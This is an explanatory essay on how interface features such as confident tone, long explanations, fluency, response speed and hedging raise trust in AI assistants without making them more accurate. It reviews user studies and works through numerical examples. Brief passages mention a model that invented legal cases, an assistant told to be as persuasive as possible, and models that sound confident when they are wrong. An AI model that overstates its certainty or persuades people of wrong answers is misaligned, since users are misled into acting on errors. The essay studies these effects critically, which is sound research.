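# Features that make AI assistants feel trustworthy without making them safer

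## What trust in an AI assistant is and when it is warranted

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to generate new text. People ask assistants about symptoms, contracts, code and savings, usually because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to check the response. Instead, they judge it by how confident and friendly it sounds, whether it comes with reasons or sources, and whether the screen shows a warning or a seal of approval.

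A trustworthiness cue is anything in a system that users take as a sign of whether to trust it. Some cues carry information about how good an answer is. Others, called reassurance features, raise trust without reducing the assistant's mistakes, improving its behavior, or helping users tell its good answers from its bad ones. Companies have a reason to like these features, since trust drives use. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) points out that producers market these systems as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for their failures. But a reassurance feature is defined by its effect on users, and designers can create one without bad intent. They may choose a friendly tone simply because users enjoy it. Describing the effect requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

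### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on an assistant when an error would have bad consequences. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery, and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, made vulnerability a strict condition, so a user trusts an assistant only if they think a bad outcome is possible and would mind it. Someone who asks for a birthday rhyme is not trusting the assistant in this sense, and an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

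Reliance is what the user does, in the simplest case accepting or rejecting an answer. Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Lee and See gave an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost their potential benefits. As an example of overreliance on a language model, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a model had made up.

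How much people rely on a system is an imperfect measure of how much they trust it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person may trust a system and still do the job by hand because the stakes are high, or accept its output without much trust because time is short. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-cultural research in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally on the advice of either. So a feature may raise questionnaire ratings without changing behaviour, or change what people accept without affecting ratings.

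Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on software, as they rely on a chair, because genuine trust requires a being that can act from good will or honour a commitment. Everett and colleagues allow that this may be correct but reply that people still treat AI as something to trust. In a study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The definition above is compatible with either view, because it covers only whether the user is willing to depend on the assistant, and leaves open whether the assistant could ever deserve the richer kind of trust that friends give each other.

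An assistant's trustworthiness is how far it actually does what users trust it to do. Psychologists often use the same word for how trustworthy something seems, which causes a lot of confusion because an assistant can seem trustworthy without being so, and vice versa. Lee and See divide trustworthiness into performance (what the system achieves), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it). An assistant can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it can be highly capable but deceptive.

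"Safer" can also mean several things. The assistant may give fewer wrong answers, it may behave less harmfully (with less deception, less flattery and less help with dangerous projects), or fewer users may come to harm. The last of these depends on the users as much as on the software. If a redesign leads users to act on mistakes they would previously have caught, the assistant can do more damage even though its accuracy has not changed. A feature has some claim to make an assistant safer if it brings about any of these improvements. A reassurance feature brings about none of them, and it can make outcomes for users worse by encouraging overreliance.

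### Warranted trust

High trust in an AI assistant can be deserved or merely lucky. To distinguish the two, Jacovi and colleagues first ask what users trust the system to do. They treat all trust in AI as trust in a contract, a stated or unstated expectation about the system's behavior, such as that it will give correct diagnoses, keep data private, or treat applicants of different races alike. A model is trustworthy *to a contract* if it is capable of keeping it. Saying only that users trust an assistant leaves out this expectation, which is the part that could turn out to be true or false.

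Even trust in the simple contract "the model will be correct" involves more than accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern, so that it does well on some kinds of cases and badly on others. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, users can depend on the model where it does well. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but users can now anticipate when it will be right, which on this account is the purpose of trust in correctness.

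Trust in an AI assistant is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would also change the trust. Trust that comes from a polished interface is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model's predictions worse. Such trust may still happen to be correct, since well-funded projects tend to have both good models and polished interfaces, and the user will not be let down as long as the model is good. Distrust is warranted when a system's real inability to keep the contract causes it, and it then protects the user from that inability.

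This may be too strict when people are choosing between products. If polish and quality go together, a shopper who picks the polished product will get a better model on average, and seems to deserve some credit for that. The objection is much weaker once people are using a product, because the screen looks equally polished whether an answer is right or wrong. The correlation also lasts only while polish is too expensive for makers of poor models to copy.

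Researchers can use this definition to test whether trust is warranted. They first measure how much people trust the system. Then they change its real trustworthiness, by handicapping the model, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people rely less on an assistant that has been wrong. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers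 counted how often students switched. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they switched 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so students relied on the assistant about equally however accurate it had been.

Another experiment in the series assigned feedback at random and used a harder final question, one that the student had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, the reliable assistant talked 67% of students out of their correct answer and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

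The study arguably measured persuasion more than trust, because the researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, the questions were ones that people tend to get wrong, and students answering quiz questions have little to lose. The students could partly tell true claims from false ones. In their first conversation, on questions they felt sure about, they gave in to a true claim 84% of the time and to a false one 57% of the time. Even without feedback, they later rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the others, but they did not act on this. The high initial reliance carries over to everyday use. Students relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation and relied on it less only in response to contrary evidence, which users outside the laboratory often get late or never. Features that make an assistant feel trustworthy therefore work on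 people who are already inclined to agree with it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Whether trust is warranted depends on what causes it. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between how much users trust the system and how trustworthy it is. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do changes trust only slightly. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust an assistant to summarise a contract but distrust it on case law. A user with high temporal specificity would adjust their trust after a software update, or when a conversation moves from a familiar subject to an obscure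 one.

A user's trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time about common medicines and 60% of the time about rare ones, and that the two come up equally often. A user who expects it to be right 75% of the time about everything has the average right, but will doubt too many answers about common medicines and believe too many about rare ones.

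A reassurance feature that looks the same on every answer can only change the overall level of trust. If trust was too low, this may well improve calibration, but it can't improve resolution, because the feature doesn't vary with the quality of the answer. Lee and See's review had already collected examples of such effects from older technology. In a survey of more than 1,400 people around 2001, the credibility of websites depended heavily on things like speed of response, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. Pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. The review's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

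### How users read the signs

Users cannot observe an AI system's trustworthiness directly. They have to judge it from cues in the interface, which can fail to convey it accurately, and users can misread the cues. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes this process in a model called MATCH. It starts with the attributes that make an AI model worth trusting: its ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it, and the integrity of its process. Cues reach the user through the content the AI generates, what the system discloses about its workings, and the design of the interaction, including details such as colours or the use of a chat window. The user may then weigh what each cue is evidence for, or judge quickly by rule of thumb.

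Most of the trouble arises when people take the quick route and rely on rules of thumb such as "an authority has approved it" or "machines are more reliable than people". They do this more when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to look closely. Liao and Sundar do not condemn this, since nobody can scrutinise everything and many rules of thumb rest on good experience. But a rule misleads when it is unfounded in the case at hand. For example, a system's agreement with a user's own opinion may be decent evidence of its ability if the user is a specialist, but not if the user is a beginner.

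Their running example is HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Eric is a patient who likes new technology and has no medical training. Jessie is a primary care doctor. Both see the same suggested diagnosis, but Jessie can compare it with her own, so for her it is good evidence of the system's ability. Eric can't make that comparison and will probably rely on a general faith in machines, so the diagnosis can reassure him without giving him evidence of that ability. He also trusts the app partly because of its sleek look and its chatbot, which have no bearing on the quality of the diagnosis.

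Schlicker and colleagues break the same process into parts, which helps to show where it fails. For a judgement to be accurate, the system must provide relevant cues and make them available, and the user must notice them and give them the right weight. A reassurance feature is typically available and easy to notice, but it has little relevance, or users give it far more weight than it deserves.

Liao and Sundar wrote with decision aids and recommender systems in mind, before ChatGPT appeared, but their model has since been applied to generative AI without much difficulty. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) applies it to people writing code with GitHub Copilot, and *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) uses it to study how labeling the source of medical text as human or AI affects trust in the text.

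From the model they derive three conditions that a cue must meet before it counts as warranted:

- **Truthful.** The maker uses the cue without intent to deceive.
- **Relevant.** The cue reflects the system's ability, intentions or process, or gives supporting evidence about them.
- **Calibrating.** The cue leads the people who actually use the system to trust it about as much as the attribute behind the cue deserves.

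The last condition matters most and is the hardest to check. The direct way to check it is to run Jacovi and colleagues' experiment, which varies the quality of the attribute to see whether trust follows. Where that is too expensive, Liao and Sundar suggest that a cue is likely to calibrate trust if its audience has the ability and motivation to process it carefully or, failing that, if it does not trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. An honest and relevant cue can still fail because its readers misunderstand it.

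### A test for reassurance features

These conditions lead to a test that applies to both a confident tone and a safety badge. The first question is whether the feature raises trust or acceptance. If it doesn't, it reassures nobody. The second is whether the feature makes the assistant more accurate or improves its conduct. If it does neither, it is justified only if it helps users tell good answers from bad. Researchers can test this by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without the feature, and comparing which ones they accept. A cue won't help users if it is untrue, irrelevant or misread. If the feature raises acceptance without improving the assistant or helping users tell right answers from wrong, it is a reassurance feature.

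The comparison has to count right and wrong answers separately, as an invented example shows. An assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. Users of the plain version accept 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Users of a more reassuring version, with the same underlying model, accept 78 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They accept eight more wrong answers, yet the feature looks harmless if the comparison uses only the total number of correct decisions, meaning right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected. That total is 80 for both versions (70 + 10 for the plain one and 78 + 2 for the reassuring one).

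The reassuring version looks worse once errors are weighted by the harm they do. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does 5 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1, which might be reasonable for advice about a drug dose. The plain version, with 10 errors of each kind, then does 10 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 60 units of harm. The reassuring version, with 18 wrong answers accepted and 2 right ones rejected, does 18 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 92.

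Yet the same feature could have helped a warier group. Imagine that users rank the answers by how convincing they find them and accept every answer above some threshold. A reassurance feature lowers the threshold without changing the ranking. The table shows one ranking at successively lower thresholds.

| Bar for accepting an answer | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | Total cost |
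|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20 | 1 | 39 | 65 |
| High | 50 | 5 | 65 | 55 |
| Moderate (the plain version) | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Low (the reassuring version) | 78 | 18 | 80 | 92 |
| None | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Users who start with a very high bar for accepting answers trust too little. If they lower it by one step, they accept 30 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, and their total penalty falls from 65 to 55. For users who start at the moderate bar, one step down adds 8 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and the penalty rises by 32. Whether reassurance helps or harms users therefore depends on how much they trusted the assistant before, which is a reason to be suspicious of any study that reports only a rise in trust.

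The wary users' gain came from their own ability to rank the answers, so less of it was due to the feature than it seems. If they had chosen which extra answers to accept at random, they could have expected at most four right answers for every wrong one, since that is the assistant's ratio, and with these stakes they need more than five to come out ahead. The gain would not be secure either, because the feature would keep their threshold for accepting answers low even if an update made the assistant much worse.

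An informative cue would change the ranking itself. If it led users of the plain version to accept 75 right answers and only 4 wrong ones, correct decisions would rise to 91 and the cost would fall to 25, lower than at any setting of the bar in the table.

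## Confident tone, fluent wording and long answers

People who are unsure of something usually pause, trail off, or say little. Listeners learn to rely on these signs, which are useful because doubt tends to cause them. An AI assistant writes fluent prose whether or not its answer is right, and it can produce three paragraphs about a book that doesn't exist. Readers who judge it as they would a person will take the lack of hesitation as a sign of knowledge.

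A sign of accuracy, such as a confident tone, is useful to the extent that it comes with right answers more often than with wrong ones. A colleague who is right 80% of the time might sound sure when giving 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she would sound sure about 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so her confident answers would be right 92% of the time. An assistant might also be right 80% of the time but sound sure 95% of the time, whether right or wrong. It would sound sure about 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so its confident answers would be right 80% of the time, the same as its answers overall. Someone who trusted the assistant's confident answers as much as the colleague's would overestimate their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

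Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new problem. Judging a source by its style is a good example, because the strategy still feels as though it works with chatbots.

### How sure a machine seems

People also seem to see machines as more certain than people who behave the same way. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the basic version, participants watched another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident the chooser was. Participants rated the robot as more confident, even though the same formulas generated the accuracy and response times of both, so the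 two performed equally well.

The result held when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz. It was weaker when the task was to categorise emotions, where people may expect less of a machine. In the last experiment, the researchers manipulated what participants believed about each agent's ability and found that these beliefs were the source of the illusion. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, which draws on an interview with Colombatto, reports that participants also took quick responses and easy-looking choices as signs of confidence.

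A user who knows better can think an assistant is sure without thinking it is right. But Colombatto and Fleming found that even illusory confidence affected how trustworthy the agents seemed and how willing people were to work with them. Their basic task involved no text, so it shows what people assume about a machine before wording has any effect.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

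Researchers need a baseline for people's impressions to measure how badly style misleads them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used the probabilities that a language model computes as it chooses each piece of text, which users don't normally see. The researchers called these probabilities the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

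In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions. For each question, they read a model's default explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered questions from an academic test, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers scored the people's estimates and the models' confidence in two ways.

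The first score is the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose someone is 90% confident about 20 answers and 60% confident about another 20, and 12 answers in each group are right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

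The second score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap is the users' ECE minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the users'. The table gives the scores used to calculate both gaps and the results of a later attempt to narrow them by matching the wording to the model's confidence.

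| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Users', default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Users', matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Users', default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Users', matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
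| | Users', default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Users', matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, users also expected far too many answers to be right. It helps to have both scores because GPT-4o mini had a calibration gap of only 0.02 but the widest discrimination gap of the three models, at 0.19. Users' overall confidence in its answers was roughly right, but it was almost unrelated to whether a particular answer was correct.

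The calibration gap may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, including many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Participants who expected its usual performance would have overrated it on this set. This affects the discrimination gap less, because expecting too much of a model raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The models are old, however, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

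### Assertive wording and length

Tone, length and content varied together in the default explanations, so a second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied tone and length separately. The researchers had the models explain each answer in a sure, somewhat sure or unsure tone. Each tone came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Every question appeared about equally often in every style, so the tone did not indicate whether the answer was right.

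Participants followed the tone anyway. For all three models, "I am sure" produced the most confidence, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". People also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are even lower than in the first experiment, probably because the arbitrary tones misled people.

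Length in this experiment is one of the clearest examples of a reassurance feature in the research, because it raised confidence without making the answers better or easier to judge. Where users already overrate a model, the extra confidence also makes their calibration worse. Not every long answer is padded, though. The explanations here justified an answer the model had already chosen, and extra words might be more useful if they gave the conditions under which the answer fails.

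A confident tone is informative if the assistant saves it for answers that are likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings for low-confidence answers with doubtful wording and high-confidence answers with assertive wording. As the table shows, users' scores improved on both measures for all three models. The method has a slight advantage because the researchers picked the cut-offs between doubtful and assertive wording that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, however, the average across all the cut-offs they tried was better than the result with default explanations.

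Knowing which answers to doubt did not make people's own answers more accurate. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little to correct the answers they doubted, though outside the laboratory they could have looked up the correct ones.

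### Ease of reading and speed

Psychologists have long found that people judge text as more credible when it is easier to read, regardless of its content. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found limits to this effect in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, where 306 people judged AI translations. Some translations were easy to read, while others kept closer to the original, which participants could see alongside. For simple stories, participants preferred the faithful version. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, they showed no reliable preference, even though the faithful version again kept more of the content. So readers rewarded substance when they could recognise it. Both kinds of translation were fluent, so the study tested the effect of extra polish and leaves open how people would judge clumsy text.

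Difficulty had a similar effect in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators judged answers from several language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the material became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also conflated criteria they were supposed to judge separately, such as correctness and relevance. The study did not compare the same answers in polished and unpolished wording, so its results don't show how much of this was due to fluency rather than fatigue or difficulty.

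The evidence on speed is less clear. A quick reply may seem competent or careless, and a slow one thoughtful or broken. For her master's thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) delayed prepared answers by 0.4 or 6 seconds and asked people whether they believed them. She expected people to prefer fast answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones. The results leaned that way in text and towards fast answers in general in voice, but neither experiment showed the predicted pattern clearly enough to rule out chance. With only 36 and 34 participants, the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. More strikingly, people believed 65% of the answers in text and 68% in voice, although they knew that half were wrong.

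A larger experiment by Tan and Nov at New York University had 240 people do common office tasks with a chatbot. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* reports that a short pause can make a response seem more thoughtful even when the model is the same. Colombatto and Fleming's participants interpreted speed the opposite way, but they were watching split-second visual choices, where deliberation has little value. A designer who wanted to reassure users would therefore have to consider what kind of task the assistant was for. Delay can also be informative, since some assistants offer a slower mode that does more computation before answering, but an artificial pause looks the same to the user and doesn't improve the answer.

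### What wrong advice does to people's own answers

Most of these studies asked people to rate someone else's answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined how people answer questions themselves. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time. Following its advice was therefore a mistake, unlike following a reliable adviser.

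In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the later experiments combined, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some people with the AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

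That comparison includes the questions people declined, for which they presumably reported little confidence, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. Participants without the AI declined 17% of questions in that experiment, so even if they reported zero confidence on all of those, their average confidence on the rest would have been about 36.

The researchers then offered 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. In the version that reminded people of this at every question, those with access to the AI consulted it 4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3. They declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. People without the AI still did much better, declining 41% and getting 27% right. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people with no money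 at stake declined 1% of questions and got 7% right.

These experiments show how readily people accept a wrong answer, but they don't isolate the effect of its wording, because no participant saw a hesitant version of the AI's advice. Long answers are an unlikely explanation, since the model had instructions to be brief. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that fluency cuts deliberation short, but they also suggest that people may trust AI or find it easier to commit to an answer when they can copy one. Either could produce the same result even if the AI's answers were badly written.

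Earlier in 2026, Shaw and Nave secretly varied the accuracy of an AI that participants could consult, and found that those who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. They called this "cognitive surrender". Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. This research, too, is more about the effect of having an answer available than about the answer's style.

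### Ordinary users and experts

Quizzes probably exaggerate some of these effects. In ordinary life, people ask about things they care about, and they can ask follow-up questions or check other sources. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and Lavnikevich gave hers a time limit. These studies also had a far higher proportion of wrong answers than most users would encounter. But ordinary users seldom get the feedback that made the students in the previous section more cautious. Real consequences should make people more careful, but stakes of a few cents made only a modest difference in the film experiments, and nobody knows how much more difference larger stakes would make. The direction of the effects of tone and length seems more likely to carry over to ordinary use than their size.

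Expertise should help, as it did for the doctor in the HealthChecker example. The translation experiment supports this indirectly, since people noticed faithfulness when the original was easy to understand. Lavnikevich's exploratory analyses also suggest that response time matters more when people find an answer hard to evaluate. But feeling knowledgeable is not enough. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who expected to score above 50% on a subject with those who expected to score less. For GPT-3.5, their AUCs were 0.600 and 0.579, a difference that could be due to chance, and their calibration errors were almost identical. These participants were members of the public rating themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how a cardiologist would judge an answer about the heart, and more relevant to how one would judge an answer about tax law.

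### When the model is nearly always right

Defenders of a confident tone can argue that it suits a model that is nearly always right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that low-confidence recommendations made people more likely to reject an AI system's accurate advice. People also rated the system as more useful when its confidence was high. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, a tone that persuades wary users to accept its answers will usually help them.

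Whether to accept all of an assistant's answers depends on the stakes. An assistant that is 98% accurate gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, so accepting them all is better than rejecting them all as long as a wrong answer does less than 49 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is true of recipes and most trivia, but it may not be true of a drug dose, where rejecting a right answer could mean only a phone call to a pharmacist.

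An average also doesn't show where the errors are. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These were often right about five of the questions, but all of them failed on the sixth, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. An assistant might answer 1,000 questions and make 20 mistakes, 19 of them on 100 questions where its internal probabilities are low. It would be right 98% of the time, so a confident tone throughout would be well calibrated on average. But if it sounded less sure about those 100 questions, users could check them for 19 of the 20 mistakes and accept the other 900 answers with only one error among them. As mistakes become rarer, users have less reason to check everything and a greater need for some sign of which answers to check.

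## Hedging and statements of uncertainty

An assistant can show which answers need checking by hedging, or using words that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure" or "this might be". A hedge seems like the opposite of a reassurance feature because it warns users that an answer may be wrong. The warning's usefulness depends on which answers the assistant hedges.

### Three kinds of hedge

A tracking hedge appears more often on answers that are more likely to be wrong, while a blanket hedge appears on every answer. A modesty hedge softens the tone and is unrelated to the chance of error, as when someone who is certain of a fact writes "I think" in an email to be polite. The table shows what users could learn from each type of hedge if an imaginary assistant got 20 of 100 answers wrong.

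| Kind of hedge | Hedged answers | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 30, of which 15 are wrong | 50% | 93% |
| Blanket | 100, of which 20 are wrong | 80% | (none) |
| Modesty | 30, of which 6 are wrong | 80% | 80% |

Users who check only the answers with a tracking hedge find 15 of the 20 mistakes with 30% of the work of checking every answer. The blanket hedge doesn't help them choose which answers to check, and it is informative only to people who thought the assistant was never wrong. The modesty hedge is more deceptive because, like a tracking hedge, it appears on only some answers. Checking those 30 answers turns up six mistakes, as many as a user could expect from 30 answers picked at random. Users can't tell from a single answer which kind of hedge it contains, so they would need a record of many answers.

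Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, provide real figures for this calculation. They put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question came in a complete version and one that lacked a vital detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Across both versions, the models hedged about 17 of every 100 answers. Of those 17, 11 were wrong (64%), as were 33 of the other 83 (40%). Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but many unhedged answers were wrong too. The wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The tracking hedge in the table would score 0.78.

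When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39% on complete questions to 52% on incomplete ones. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The study may understate how much assistants hedge, because the models were told to answer concisely and the raters did not count "likely" as a hedge.

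### Doubt in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect users' decisions in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. They chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The fourth group had no AI. Everyone could consult other sources. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

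| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. Impersonal doubt had effects in the same direction, but they were small enough to be due to chance. People without the AI got the most answers right, probably because they did their own research. They reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group with plain answers. Hedges restored some of this searching. In the first-person group, people searched for 34% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. On questions the AI got wrong, people without it answered 65% correctly, compared with 33% for people who saw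 its answers. On questions it got right, people without it answered 78% correctly, compared with 89% for people who saw its answers.

Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate by making them less ready to accept answers from a system that was wrong half the time. In an exploratory analysis, impersonal doubt about an answer lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% where the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% where the AI was wrong. If those effects held for an assistant that was right 80% of the time, the hedge would lower overall accuracy by 9.4 percentage points (0.8 × 11.7) through its effect on right answers and raise it by only 3.0 (0.2 × 15.2) through its effect on wrong ones. First-person doubt would roughly break even. A random hedge could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, since the gain would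 then count for 15.2 against a loss of 9.4. A hedge that tracked how likely the answer was to be wrong would get more of the gain with less of the loss.

### Trust in the speaker and belief in the claim

An expression of doubt suggests that a claim is uncertain and that the speaker is willing to admit uncertainty. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of how to discuss unknowns in health, describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists as more trustworthy, but no more or less expert, when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their own work.

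Some people respond to chatbots in the same way. For their master's thesis at Aalborg University, Jacobsen, Hansen and Argot had 24 people ask a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot answered in either a confident or a doubtful style, and referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Witten (2025), in *How the chatbot earns your Trust*, reports that confident answers seemed more credible and made the chatbot appear more competent. Yet some participants found the doubtful chatbot more honest, human and humble, and some lost trust in the chatbot when it was too assertive without backing up its answers. Because the thesis had so few participants, it is better evidence that these reactions exist than of how common they are.

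In the medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced people's confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, but barely changed their ratings of the system's ability, good intentions and integrity (3.90 and 3.86). People also became less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such hedges.

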